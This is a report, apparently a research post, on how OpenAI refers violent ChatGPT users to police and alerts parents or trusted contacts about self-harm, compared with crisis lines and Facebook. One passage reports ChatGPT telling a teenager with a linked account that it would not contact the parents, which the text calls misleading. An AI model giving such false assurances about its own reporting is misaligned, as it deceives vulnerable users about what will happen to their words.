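In the meantime OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, work with the government on its criteria, improve its search for banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. O'Leary also listed "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" among the subjects the company would work on, without committing to any particular figures.

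### More than 200 referrals

The October announcement was a small first step by OpenAI toward such transparency. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, what share concerned threats against a particular person, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. It also did not say how many flagged cases its reviewers had read or how many referrals were mistaken. Bot Mutiny adds that outsiders cannot check the total OpenAI reported.

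Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day, or one for every six million of the 1.2 billion weekly users. That rate looks very selective, but we can't tell much from it about whether OpenAI selects the right people.

The murder rate isn't enough to estimate recall, because nobody knows how many people revealed to ChatGPT that they were dangerous. Worldwide, there are roughly 5 or 6 homicides a year for every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users kill at the same rate, they commit around 16,000 homicides a quarter, and 200 referrals would cover little more than 1% of them even if every referral had prevented a killing. That doesn't mean OpenAI misses 99% of killers, since most of them presumably never mention their plans to a chatbot, and many don't plan at all.

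OpenAI could publish a more useful figure, the number of users it banned for violence without telling the police. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, banned in June 2025, was one of them. If OpenAI banned 400 people for violence in the quarter and referred 200, its reviewers referred half of them. If it banned 40,000, they referred one in 200, and a great deal depends on how well they chose. An outside expert could review a random sample of the cases OpenAI did not refer and estimate how many it should have reported.

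It is also unclear what counts as a referral. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that after the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six, OpenAI identified an account linked to the suspect and gave it to the police. The company acted on its own initiative, as it did with the second Tumbler Ridge account. Both disclosures could be counted as referrals, although they came too late to prevent the attacks. Some of the 200 referrals may be of this kind, and a company could report a rising total by getting better at finding the accounts of people already under arrest, without preventing any attacks.

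Even a breakdown of referrals by country could mislead. OpenAI reported a Brazilian user to the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A table organized by the agency that received OpenAI's report would list that case under the United States.

### An arrest in Florida

According to Rijo, OpenAI wrote that its referrals were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports in support. One is about the Brazilian user. The other, from a Florida television station, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, probably that of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst.

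Zhou began writing to ChatGPT about his ex-girlfriend in March 2026, a few weeks after she left him. His messages soon turned from the breakup to rape, murder and suicide. According to *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026), he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, and described waiting outside her gym with flowers and shooting her and then himself if she rejected him. He also named weapons he claimed to have bought.

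In May, OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI, which passed the case to the Palm Beach County sheriff along with about two months of his messages. Deputies visited the woman to check that she was safe. She had been receiving threats from anonymous numbers and had kept screenshots, which detectives matched to what Zhou had told ChatGPT. She had not gone to the police, partly because she hoped he would stop and still had feelings for him.

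The sheriff's office arrested Zhou that month. He spent two days in jail before posting a $100,000 bond. On August 13, he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. According to court records cited in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), the judge sentenced him to eight years of probation, the first two with a GPS ankle monitor, and ordered a mental health evaluation and a program for abusers. Zhou may not own weapons or contact the woman, who approved the plea agreement.

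The police found that Zhou had been threatening a real woman, and they could establish this from her phone without relying on his chats. This is good evidence that the referral was right. Without OpenAI's report, they might not have heard of him until much later, if at all.

The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI prevented a murder, because nobody can know what Zhou would have done otherwise. His lawyer blamed a mental health episode and said Zhou did not own any guns, although Zhou had told ChatGPT that he did. Zhou had also sent the woman pictures of a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but the pictures don't prove that he owned the weapons.

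The case also shows how much an outcome figure would depend on what the company counted. Zhou would appear in a count of arrests or guilty pleas, but not in a count of convictions or prison sentences. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means that the court does not formally convict the defendant, so OpenAI would count this referral as an error if it measured its precision by convictions.

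The total of 200 also doesn't show how quickly referrals reach police. Neither Colton nor Lopez reports when OpenAI's software first flagged Zhou. If he set his deadline in March or April, that month had ended before the sheriff heard about him, and even an accurate referral would have come too late had he kept to it.

The case can't show whether lowering the threshold was a good idea, because Zhou's messages included a target, a means and a time, and would probably have met a much stricter standard. Judging the flexible criteria requires knowing what happened to people whose messages left out some of these details, and OpenAI has published nothing about them.

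### An arrest in Brazil

The Brazilian case is less clear, and the account of it is third-hand. Rijo relies on a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, and OpenAI linked to the same site. The user, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo, allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Lopez, he wanted to avoid paying child support. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy.

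The restrictions suggest that the authorities still considered him a possible danger. But the restrictions are conditions of release, and his lawyer maintains that he is innocent. Lopez calls the arrest "timely," which assumes that the man would have carried out the plan.

His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. The same thing apparently happened in Florida. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, says a deputy noticed that the file contained Zhou's messages without the chatbot's answers. The deputy still thought the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

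The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because the meaning of a user's message can depend on what the chatbot said before it. "I would wait by his car" reads differently if ChatGPT has just asked what the villain of a novel should do next, or if ChatGPT suggested the car park first. OpenAI wrote in April that its reviewers need the surrounding conversation because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. If the police receive only half of the conversation, they have less information than the reviewer who decided to call them.

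There are good reasons to leave out ChatGPT's replies. The user's own words are the best evidence of their intent, and a company should probably disclose as little data as it can in an emergency. But OpenAI also has an interest in withholding the replies, since they could show that ChatGPT encouraged the plan. The omission may have mattered little in Florida, because the woman's screenshots supported the case. The replies could matter much more in Brazil, where Rijo mentions no comparable evidence.

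### Why successes can't give an error rate

The two arrests that OpenAI used to illustrate its 200 referrals seem to come from the previous quarter. The referrals began in July. If the Florida link does refer to Zhou, OpenAI reported him in May. The Brazilian had been in custody for 54 days by August 13, so the police must have detained him around June 20. The public doesn't know the outcome of any of the 200 referrals.

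Even if the two cases were among the 200 referrals, they would show only that at least 1% of the referrals were right. The company chose them because they supported its claim, so unlike a random sample, they can't be used to estimate how many of the other 198 were right.

Correct referrals are more likely to make the news than mistaken ones, so more examples from the news would not solve the problem. An arrest produces court records and a press conference. But suppose OpenAI reports a woman who was writing a revenge story, and two officers visit her, look around and leave. There would be no court case, she might be too embarrassed to tell anyone, and she might never find out that OpenAI was involved.

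Missed cases become visible only when somebody gets hurt. If OpenAI fails to report a man who then changes his mind, nobody will count him as a missed case, even though what he wrote might have justified a referral. The public record will therefore consist mostly of arrests and massacres, and it would look much the same whether OpenAI was wrong in 5% of its referrals or 80%.

### When governments ask for data

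OpenAI publishes more detailed figures about information that flows to governments at their own request.

| Type of request | What the agency asks for | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | Name, email address, payment details and similar data | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | Text or files that a user sent or received | 75 | 62 | 146 |
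| Emergency | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The table excludes US national security requests, which the law lets OpenAI report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of them for the second half of 2025.

Emergency requests and referrals are easy to confuse because the terms used for them are similar. In the Florida case, the sheriff's documents called OpenAI's report an "emergency disclosure," but OpenAI defines an emergency request as a formal request from a law enforcement agency. The report about Zhou would not be among the 28 unless the police had also sent such a request. The same investigation can appear in both sets of figures, for example if OpenAI refers a user and detectives later serve a search warrant for the rest of the account.

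OpenAI handed over data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025, and it gave no reasons for the other nine. It may have found no matching account or doubted that there was an emergency. Its website lists 28 emergency requests for early 2026 but not how many led to a disclosure. The number may have risen because more detectives realized that a chatbot's records can help them, so the increase doesn't show that ChatGPT's users became more dangerous.

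The comparison suggests that, in emergencies, OpenAI gives the police information far more often on its own initiative than at their request. The periods differ, but it made one disclosure on request in six months and more than 200 referrals in three. Its formal statistics therefore cover the less common kind of disclosure in more detail. For requests, OpenAI publishes how many it received, how many it answered and how many accounts were affected. For referrals, it could similarly publish how many cases it investigated, how many it reported and how many people were involved.

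### The promised safety report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers, and to include anonymized examples, policy changes, and "relevant data to support these findings."

OpenAI has committed to little else. It has not promised to publish the number of referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans, or any error rate. It did say that the report would cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, which is promising because showing that a safeguard is effective would seem to require reporting how often it fails. But the company will decide which findings are meaningful and which data support them. No law requires the report, so OpenAI could also change its contents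 between editions or stop publishing it.

ChatGPT changed during the period that the first edition will cover. OpenAI said in its October announcement that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause a user's account after several such endings. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, expected the new safeguards to start within weeks. A single total for the half year would combine several months without them and a few weeks with them. Quarterly figures would be better, and would also show how the last three months compared with the 200 referrals of the summer.

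Ending chats could raise or lower the number of referrals. A user who loses several conversations may attract a reviewer's attention sooner. Or he may take his plans to another chatbot, or stop describing them, before he has written enough for anyone to judge how serious he is. Zhou wrote for about two months, and the accumulated detail about weapons and the woman's movements alarmed the deputies. If ChatGPT had cut him off in the first week, he might have calmed down, or OpenAI might never have learned enough to report him. A fall in referrals after the change could therefore mean that users calmed down or that OpenAI learned too little to report them.

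Many of the people OpenAI reports to the police in December will still be waiting for a court, or for a decision on whether to charge them, when the first edition appears. Even Zhou's case, which moved quickly, took almost three months from the referral to the guilty plea. To give a fair picture of what its referrals led to, OpenAI would have to ask the police what happened in the same cases and include the results in the next edition.

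## Alerts to parents, trusted contacts and emergency services

OpenAI may tell the police about users who threaten other people. When users are a danger only to themselves, it may instead alert a teenager's parent or someone an adult user has nominated. OpenAI launched the parental alerts in September 2025 and the adult version, Trusted Contact, in May 2026.

### What a parent learns

Parental alerts work only between linked accounts. The parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and once the other accepts, alerts are on by default. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the original design, in which a small team reviews what the software detects and contacts the parent if there are signs of "acute distress."

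OpenAI's alerts to parents first covered self-harm. The company then extended them to teenagers whose accounts it deactivates over violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026) and announced alerts about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* does not list psychosis or mania as triggers, so a teenager who has not slept for four days and hears voices may not trigger an alert unless they also mention harming themselves.

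If a 15-year-old writes that she has been cutting herself and a reviewer considers the concern serious, her mother gets an alert that ChatGPT detected a prompt that may be related to suicide or self-harm, perhaps with links to support. The alert does not include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not share it if she asks. The alerts that outside testers received in August and September 2026 also left out the time of the conversation, so she could not tell from one whether her daughter had written to ChatGPT ten minutes earlier or the night before.

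Leaving out the transcript protects the daughter's privacy, but the mother then has to judge the danger with much less information than the reviewer had.

### How Trusted Contact differs

| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| User | Teenager with a linked parent or guardian | Adult with a personal account |
| Recipient | One parent or guardian | One adult, nominated by the user |
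| Triggers | Self-harm, disordered eating, deactivation over violence | Suicide |
| Warning to the user before human review | None described | Always |
| Target time | Under one hour | Under one hour |
| Transcript | No | No |
| Who can end the arrangement | Either person; OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does | Either person |

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, this feature sends a conversation to human reviewers only after ChatGPT has warned the user that it may notify their contact. The user therefore knows when a stranger may soon read what they wrote. The warning also gives someone who doesn't want help time to reassure their contact or turn off their phone.

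OpenAI tells the trusted contact that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, and asks them to call emergency services if they fear immediate danger. It also admits that a notice may not reflect what the user is feeling, which makes a mistaken notice hard to define. Reviewers only have to decide that a conversation *may* indicate a serious concern, and a notice about somebody who was never suicidal could meet that standard.

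Clinicians have mixed views of the feature. The head of the American Psychological Association, which advised OpenAI on the feature, endorsed it in the launch announcement because social connection protects people in distress. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, describes focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

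Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. She doubts that a bot can change that belief or replace a clinician who helps a patient choose the right contact. The people in Whiteside's groups already knew how much other people could help them, so each psychologist may be right about a different group of users.

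### Whether OpenAI calls emergency services

OpenAI does not appear to have changed its policy for adults since August 2025, when it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. It made no exception for minors then, but Sam Altman soon proposed one. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports that he told the interviewer Tucker Carlson it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a minor whose parents the company could not reach, but that the change was not final.

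Altman also feared that as many as 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT and then kill themselves. Roughly 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week, and about a tenth of humanity used ChatGPT at the time, so one would expect close to 1,500 deaths a week if its users died by suicide at the average rate. The number probably comes from a calculation like this, not from a count of deaths that OpenAI had traced to chats. It would be too high if many of those people never mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

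On September 16, 2025, Altman (2025) promised more firmly in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm." When the parental alerts launched two weeks later, OpenAI was still working out how and when to contact the authorities. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that the update already let law enforcement receive notifications, a claim that went further than OpenAI's own announcement.

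In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT directs people to seek emergency help in the most serious self-harm cases. It mentioned notifying the police only in cases of harm to others. OpenAI's help page on parental controls advises parents to call emergency services themselves. Neither the April text nor the help page confirms that OpenAI set up the process Altman promised for minors.

Altman's promise would be difficult to carry out. OpenAI contacts parents by email, text or push notification, but the process it describes includes no step for parents to confirm that they have read the message. A reviewer may therefore not know whether a parent is asleep or already with the teenager. If a teenager has no linked parent, OpenAI may have nobody to contact. Read literally, the promise would then have OpenAI contact the authorities if harm seemed imminent, even though nobody who knows the teenager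 had checked whether the alarm was real.

The policy for adults avoids unnecessary police visits, but an adult in immediate danger who has not nominated a contact gets only what ChatGPT shows on the screen. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, argues in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a person who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk. A friend who gets a text message from OpenAI usually doesn't have that training. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT, which would be closer to what Wilcox wants.

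### An outside test of parental alerts

The most detailed outside check is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. The institute's testers created more than a dozen free accounts for fictional teenagers and linked each one to a parent account before chatting.

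The testers played four characters, two who talked about suicide or self-harm and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

Alerts did arrive in longer tests, in which the institute used two paid accounts for several weeks each.

| Test account | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Timing |
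|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-year-old, before the August 2026 launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another 13-year-old, after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) takes its headline figures from the second row. The figures are correct, but counting alerts per prompt is the wrong way to judge whether parents found out. A parent needs to hear about a crisis once, or perhaps again if it gets worse, and 251 alerts in a few weeks would be useless. Both long-running accounts eventually produced alerts, and none of the new accounts did.

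The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a suicide plan for the first time without their parents getting an alert. But the long-running accounts also differed from the others in that they were paid and they sent hundreds of prompts, and the larger number of prompts gave them many more chances to trigger an alert.

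OpenAI also told the institute after the tests that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time and others for more, but the institute does not report how many. Half of the characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not switch on alerts for eating disorders until September 10, partway through the testing.

The estimate of the alert rate depends heavily on how many accounts could have produced an alert. If 12 could have and none did, the true rate for such conversations is probably below about 22%. If only three could have, the lack of alerts is compatible with a rate as high as 63%.

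OpenAI also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. This objection is fair for the summer tests but weaker for the new accounts. Those accounts were free, and the institute used only paid accounts before the August launch, so it must have tested them after the launch.

The test also can't show where the process failed. The software may have missed the disclosures, or it may have flagged them and a reviewer dismissed them. OpenAI could find out from its own records, and would then know whether to fix the software or retrain its reviewers.

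Speed is easier to judge. When the alerts launched in 2025, MindSite News expected them to arrive hours after a flag, and OpenAI has since committed to sending them within one hour. The two alerts after the August launch met that target. An alert before that launch took three days, but a later message may have triggered it, in which case the review itself could have been quick. The institute found that some AI mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. A call also lets the caller find out whether the parent has understood.

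### When the parent is the danger

One of the institute's characters, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father and asks ChatGPT for a plan to end her life. She tells the chatbot that her father will kill her if it contacts him. The institute counts the lack of an alert as a failure for all four characters, but alerting Amara's father might have been a worse mistake.

OpenAI checks a parent's identity before linking the accounts, and its representative asked Tech Times UK to imagine connecting a teenager to "the wrong parent" or a bad actor. The checks can help establish that a man is Amara's father, but not that it is safe to alert him. Amara can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If she unlinks him, OpenAI tells him, which could provoke him. An adult in her position could use Trusted Contact to nominate an aunt or a friend. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring a similar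 option for teenagers, with parental oversight, but Trusted Contact is still limited to adults.

An alert can do damage in a loving family too. A reviewer might take a boy's song lyrics about suicide literally and alert his parents. Because they cannot read the lyrics, they might search his room and take away his phone, and he might unlink his account from theirs that night. If he became suicidal a year later, OpenAI would have no parent to alert.

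### When nobody tells the parents

An alert can be missed at any of several steps. The table follows 1,000 imaginary teenagers in serious danger who have all told ChatGPT about it. The percentages are invented.

| Step | Share who pass | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT treats the account as a teenager's | 80% | 800 |
| A parent has linked their account | 25% | 200 |
| The software flags the danger | 80% | 160 |
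| A reviewer agrees that it is serious | 75% | 120 |
| The parent sees the alert in time | 90% | 108 |

In this example, only about 11% of the parents find out in time. Perfect detection software would raise their number from 108 to 135, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 216. A company could therefore report excellent detection and still leave most parents uninformed.

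Low enrollment is a realistic concern. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

The first step may also fail often. For seven days, the institute's testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to write about middle school, puberty and needing rides from their parents. ChatGPT sometimes correctly stated that the user was 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth date may therefore never become eligible for an alert.

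Sophie Rottenberg's case shows what the lack of an alert can mean for a family, although she was an adult and died before Trusted Contact existed. She killed herself in February 2025, aged 29, after confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found the nearly 1,800-page conversation on Rottenberg's laptop.

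ChatGPT had suggested that Rottenberg contact 988, but it is unclear whether she did. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, and Reiley has campaigned for the AI industry to change. Trusted Contact might have helped if Rottenberg had nominated someone before her condition worsened, but she was hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her, so she might well have declined.

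### Whether alerts make people hide their distress

Rottenberg's case supports arguments both for and against alerts. If people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else, the company that makes it may be the only one able to warn their families. But people may confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to find out, and alerts could stop them from confiding without making them any safer.

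The concern is plausible. In the survey of chatbot users by Varadarajan and colleagues, described earlier, about a fifth feared what might happen if they told a professional how they felt. One of the institute's characters doesn't want to return to residential treatment for her eating disorder, so she would have good reason to stop mentioning her symptoms if she expected ChatGPT to tell her parents. Neither example shows how many people hide how they feel because of alerts.

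Some teenagers may not realize that alerts exist. The institute published a screenshot in which ChatGPT tells a 16-year-old with a linked account that it won't contact their parents. Such an answer might keep a frightened teenager talking, but it is misleading when OpenAI can alert the parents, and a teenager who learned of the alerts only when their parents received one might never trust the chatbot again. The warning in Trusted Contact is more honest, but it may also teach users which phrases to avoid.

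In another conversation, a tester described hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory but still recommended talking to an adult. It isn't clear whether deleting the memory would affect a later safety review.

Altman has argued that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with doctors and lawyers, with exceptions for threats to someone's life. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of privacy. That seems reasonable if alerts reach parents who can help, but if they mainly lead teenagers to keep quiet, the policy reduces their privacy without making them safer.

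OpenAI could investigate whether alerts lead users to conceal suicidal thoughts by introducing future alerts to randomly chosen groups at different times. If users with the new alerts disclosed suicidal thoughts less often than users still waiting for them, concealment would be a likely explanation, although some users might also be getting better.

### Other companies

In July 2026, Meta announced a similar system that will alert parents if a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*). The new tools also include emergency response features (ABC News, 2026, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*).

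Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, six months before OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) calls them similar to OpenAI's, but that does not mean they include crisis alerts. Anthropic's crisis banner, described earlier, offers help to the user, who decides whether to tell anyone else. Google also has a crisis feature in Gemini, but showing a user where to find help does not alert their family.

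Alerts would also depend on how well each company's system recognizes that a user is in trouble. Working with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that all four consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions common among young people. They had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, so alerts limited to such talk might work better than alerts for psychosis or eating disorders.

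### "Good adoption" and other missing numbers

OpenAI has described the use of its alerts mostly in qualitative terms. In February 2026, it reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls. In April, it said parental alerts happen in "rare cases," and in September a spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

"Good adoption" is too vague to show how many users have nominated a contact. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had done so, OpenAI could truthfully report 12 million sign-ups, but 99% of suicidal users would have no nominated contact if they enrolled at the same rate as everyone else.

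NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users she asked had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts. Wilcox would prefer to offer it to everyone before an emergency.

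None of these statements gives the number of linked accounts, how many alerts OpenAI has sent, what share arrived within an hour, or how many were mistaken. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "measure and publish" what it learns about teenagers, but it did not commit to any of these figures. *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) quotes Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law. She argues that nobody can hold OpenAI to its word if the company polices itself.

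OpenAI could easily count the alerts it sends, but it would have to contact families again to find out how many were mistaken. It could ask parents a week after an alert whether the danger was real and whether the alert helped. It would also have to ask the teenagers, because a father like Amara's might report that the alert was very useful.

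## What older alert systems have reported about outcomes

Crisis lines, social networks, schools and child protection groups were alerting the police and other services about people in danger long before AI companies were, and some have recorded what happened after their alerts. Their experience gives an idea of how much AI companies could learn about their own escalations, and of how such data can be flawed.

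### How often crisis lines send help

The 988 Lifeline, to which ChatGPT refers Americans, is a network of more than 200 independently run crisis centers. Its counselors should contact emergency services only when someone's life is in immediate danger and they can't agree with that person on a less intrusive plan. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, analyzed several years of dispatch records for Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers the network.

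| Centers, 2019–2023 | Emergency services sent | With consent | Without consent | Person not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local centers that reported data | 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls (2.0%) | 16,779 | 16,402 | 5,578 |
| National backup centers | 19,457 of 1,155,584 calls (1.7%) | 10,125 | 7,281 | 2,051 |

The 988 Lifeline states on its website that callers consent to over half of these dispatches. In Drapeau's data, callers consented to 46% of all dispatches, or 53% if one excludes those where responders couldn't find the person. The website may rely on newer data.

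The rate also depends on which calls one counts. In a 2012 study that Drapeau describes, counselors at eight centers reported on 491 calls in which they considered the risk imminent. They sent emergency services in about 44% of these calls, in most cases without the caller's cooperation. A caller who is close to suicide can therefore expect a rate nearer to 44% than to the 2% the network advertises.

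Centers can also differ greatly in how readily they send help. In 2007, one center sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. The network's own policy document suggested that the centers had substantially different approaches to imminent risk, though the second center may also have had more desperate callers. Different approaches to risk could likewise make two AI companies' referral totals differ by a factor of 17 or more.

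#### Missed emergencies

Researchers have also estimated missed escalations at crisis lines, and OpenAI has published no such estimate. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on calls at 13 centers and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counselors sent emergency services in only six of them. In eight, the caller changed their mind about the attempt, and in ten, the counselor did not try to start a rescue. The crisis lines' network wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response.

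In the 2012 study, counselors sent help in 77% of attempts in progress. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the counselors filled in the forms themselves and may have left out calls they had handled badly. But the earlier researchers listened to calls whether or not anyone had escalated them, and they found a serious failure that a count of six dispatches could not have revealed.

The network still has trouble with basic counting. Some centers submitted two conflicting reports for the same month. Twice, a center reported receiving no calls in a month but answering some. It is also unclear whether a caller whose risk fell during the conversation still counts as having been at imminent risk. Drapeau recommends that all centers collect data in the same way. AI companies could agree on a common method before they have years of incompatible records.

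#### After the call

The dispatch records end with the call, so they can't show whether an ambulance saved a life or frightened somebody who was never going to attempt suicide. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the government measures the 988 line's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the time taken to answer. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* reports early signs of improvement in suicide-related outcomes, but a counselor can't learn from such trends what happened to a particular caller.

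Crisis Text Line offers support by text message. According to its *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), 3% of conversations involved an imminent risk of suicide, and the service "de-escalated" 69% of those texters. The rest needed emergency services, which fits its statement that 99% of all conversations end without a rescue. De-escalation describes how the texter seemed by the end of the conversation, not what happened afterward, so someone who claimed to feel safe in order to be left alone would probably count as a success.

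A reported success rate can also change because the definition of success changes. NRI (2024), which collects data from state mental health agencies, reported that the median state's crisis centers had "successfully addressed" 93.4% of contacts in 2023. NRI's *State Mental Health Agency Support for Crisis Contact Centers, 2024* (2025) gives 69% for the following year. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first covers contacts that needed no dispatch and the second covers those that the centers resolved without a referral to any additional care.

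#### When someone else makes the call

Unlike a 988 caller, who has decided to ask for help, a ChatGPT user whose message triggers a flag may not have wanted help from anyone. The reviewer also has only the text to assess, whereas a 988 counselor can ask the caller questions.

A call from a worried friend or relative is a better comparison, because the person at risk hasn't asked for anything. Between April and September 2021, 163 centers sent emergency services after 2,242 such calls. Excluding people who couldn't be found, 64% of these dispatches went ahead without the person's consent, compared with 49% in the same centers' main figures. An escalation by a company is likely to be unwelcome at least as often.

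In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults worried that 988 would send the police if they used it, and 40% worried that they would have to go to the hospital. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) argues that the hotline violates callers' consent and compromises their safety. People can choose whether to call 988, so they may well have stronger fears about a chatbot whose company can alert others on its own initiative.

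### Facebook's wellness checks

In 2017, Facebook began using pattern recognition to find posts and live videos in which people seemed to express suicidal thoughts. Trained reviewers looked at the results and could ask local authorities to check on someone who seemed in imminent danger. OpenAI now handles threats to other people in a similar way.

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 of these "wellness checks" in a month. By September 2018, the total had passed 1,000, according to Facebook (2018). In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year (quoted in Advisory Board, 2019).

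The number of checks probably didn't more than triple in two months. The September total covers only cases that Facebook's software found, while Zuckerberg's total may also include cases that began with a report from a friend. Journalists still used the 3,500 figure to describe what the software did.

Facebook would not disclose its software's accuracy rate or how many of the 3,500 checks were real emergencies, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Mason Marks, a legal scholar quoted in the story, objected that a "black box of algorithms" could send the police to someone's door. He also wanted Facebook to check whether the program was making people less frank about suicide.

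Marks developed the criticism in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). A medical researcher who finds a suicidal statement in a patient's record can read further to see whether the patient later attempted suicide. Facebook had no such record, so it had to guess which posts were serious. Marks's conclusion that its approach was "inherently inaccurate" goes too far, because software can be accurate even if nobody has measured its accuracy, and a later suicide attempt is a poor test of whether a check was justified. But without data on outcomes, Facebook could measure little more than how often its software agreed with its own reviewers.

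Facebook could have asked the police officers who carried out the checks what they found. The New York Times reviewed four police reports and, according to Advisory Board's summary, found signs that the program did not always work as intended. Four reports are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that outsiders can examine a company's alerts without its help if they get records from the agencies that received them. Outsiders might be able to examine OpenAI's police referrals in the same way.

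No such research seems to have followed on a larger scale. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* finds no public research on the program's accuracy or effectiveness. Meta's *Suicide prevention* now says the company's alerts to emergency services "have saved lives." That is probably true, but it doesn't show how accurate the alerts are, because a program could save lives even if nine in ten of its alerts were wrong.

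A missed case may matter less on Facebook than in a chatbot, because a post usually has other readers who can report it or call the person themselves. Nobody but the company is likely to see a private conversation with ChatGPT.

### School monitoring software

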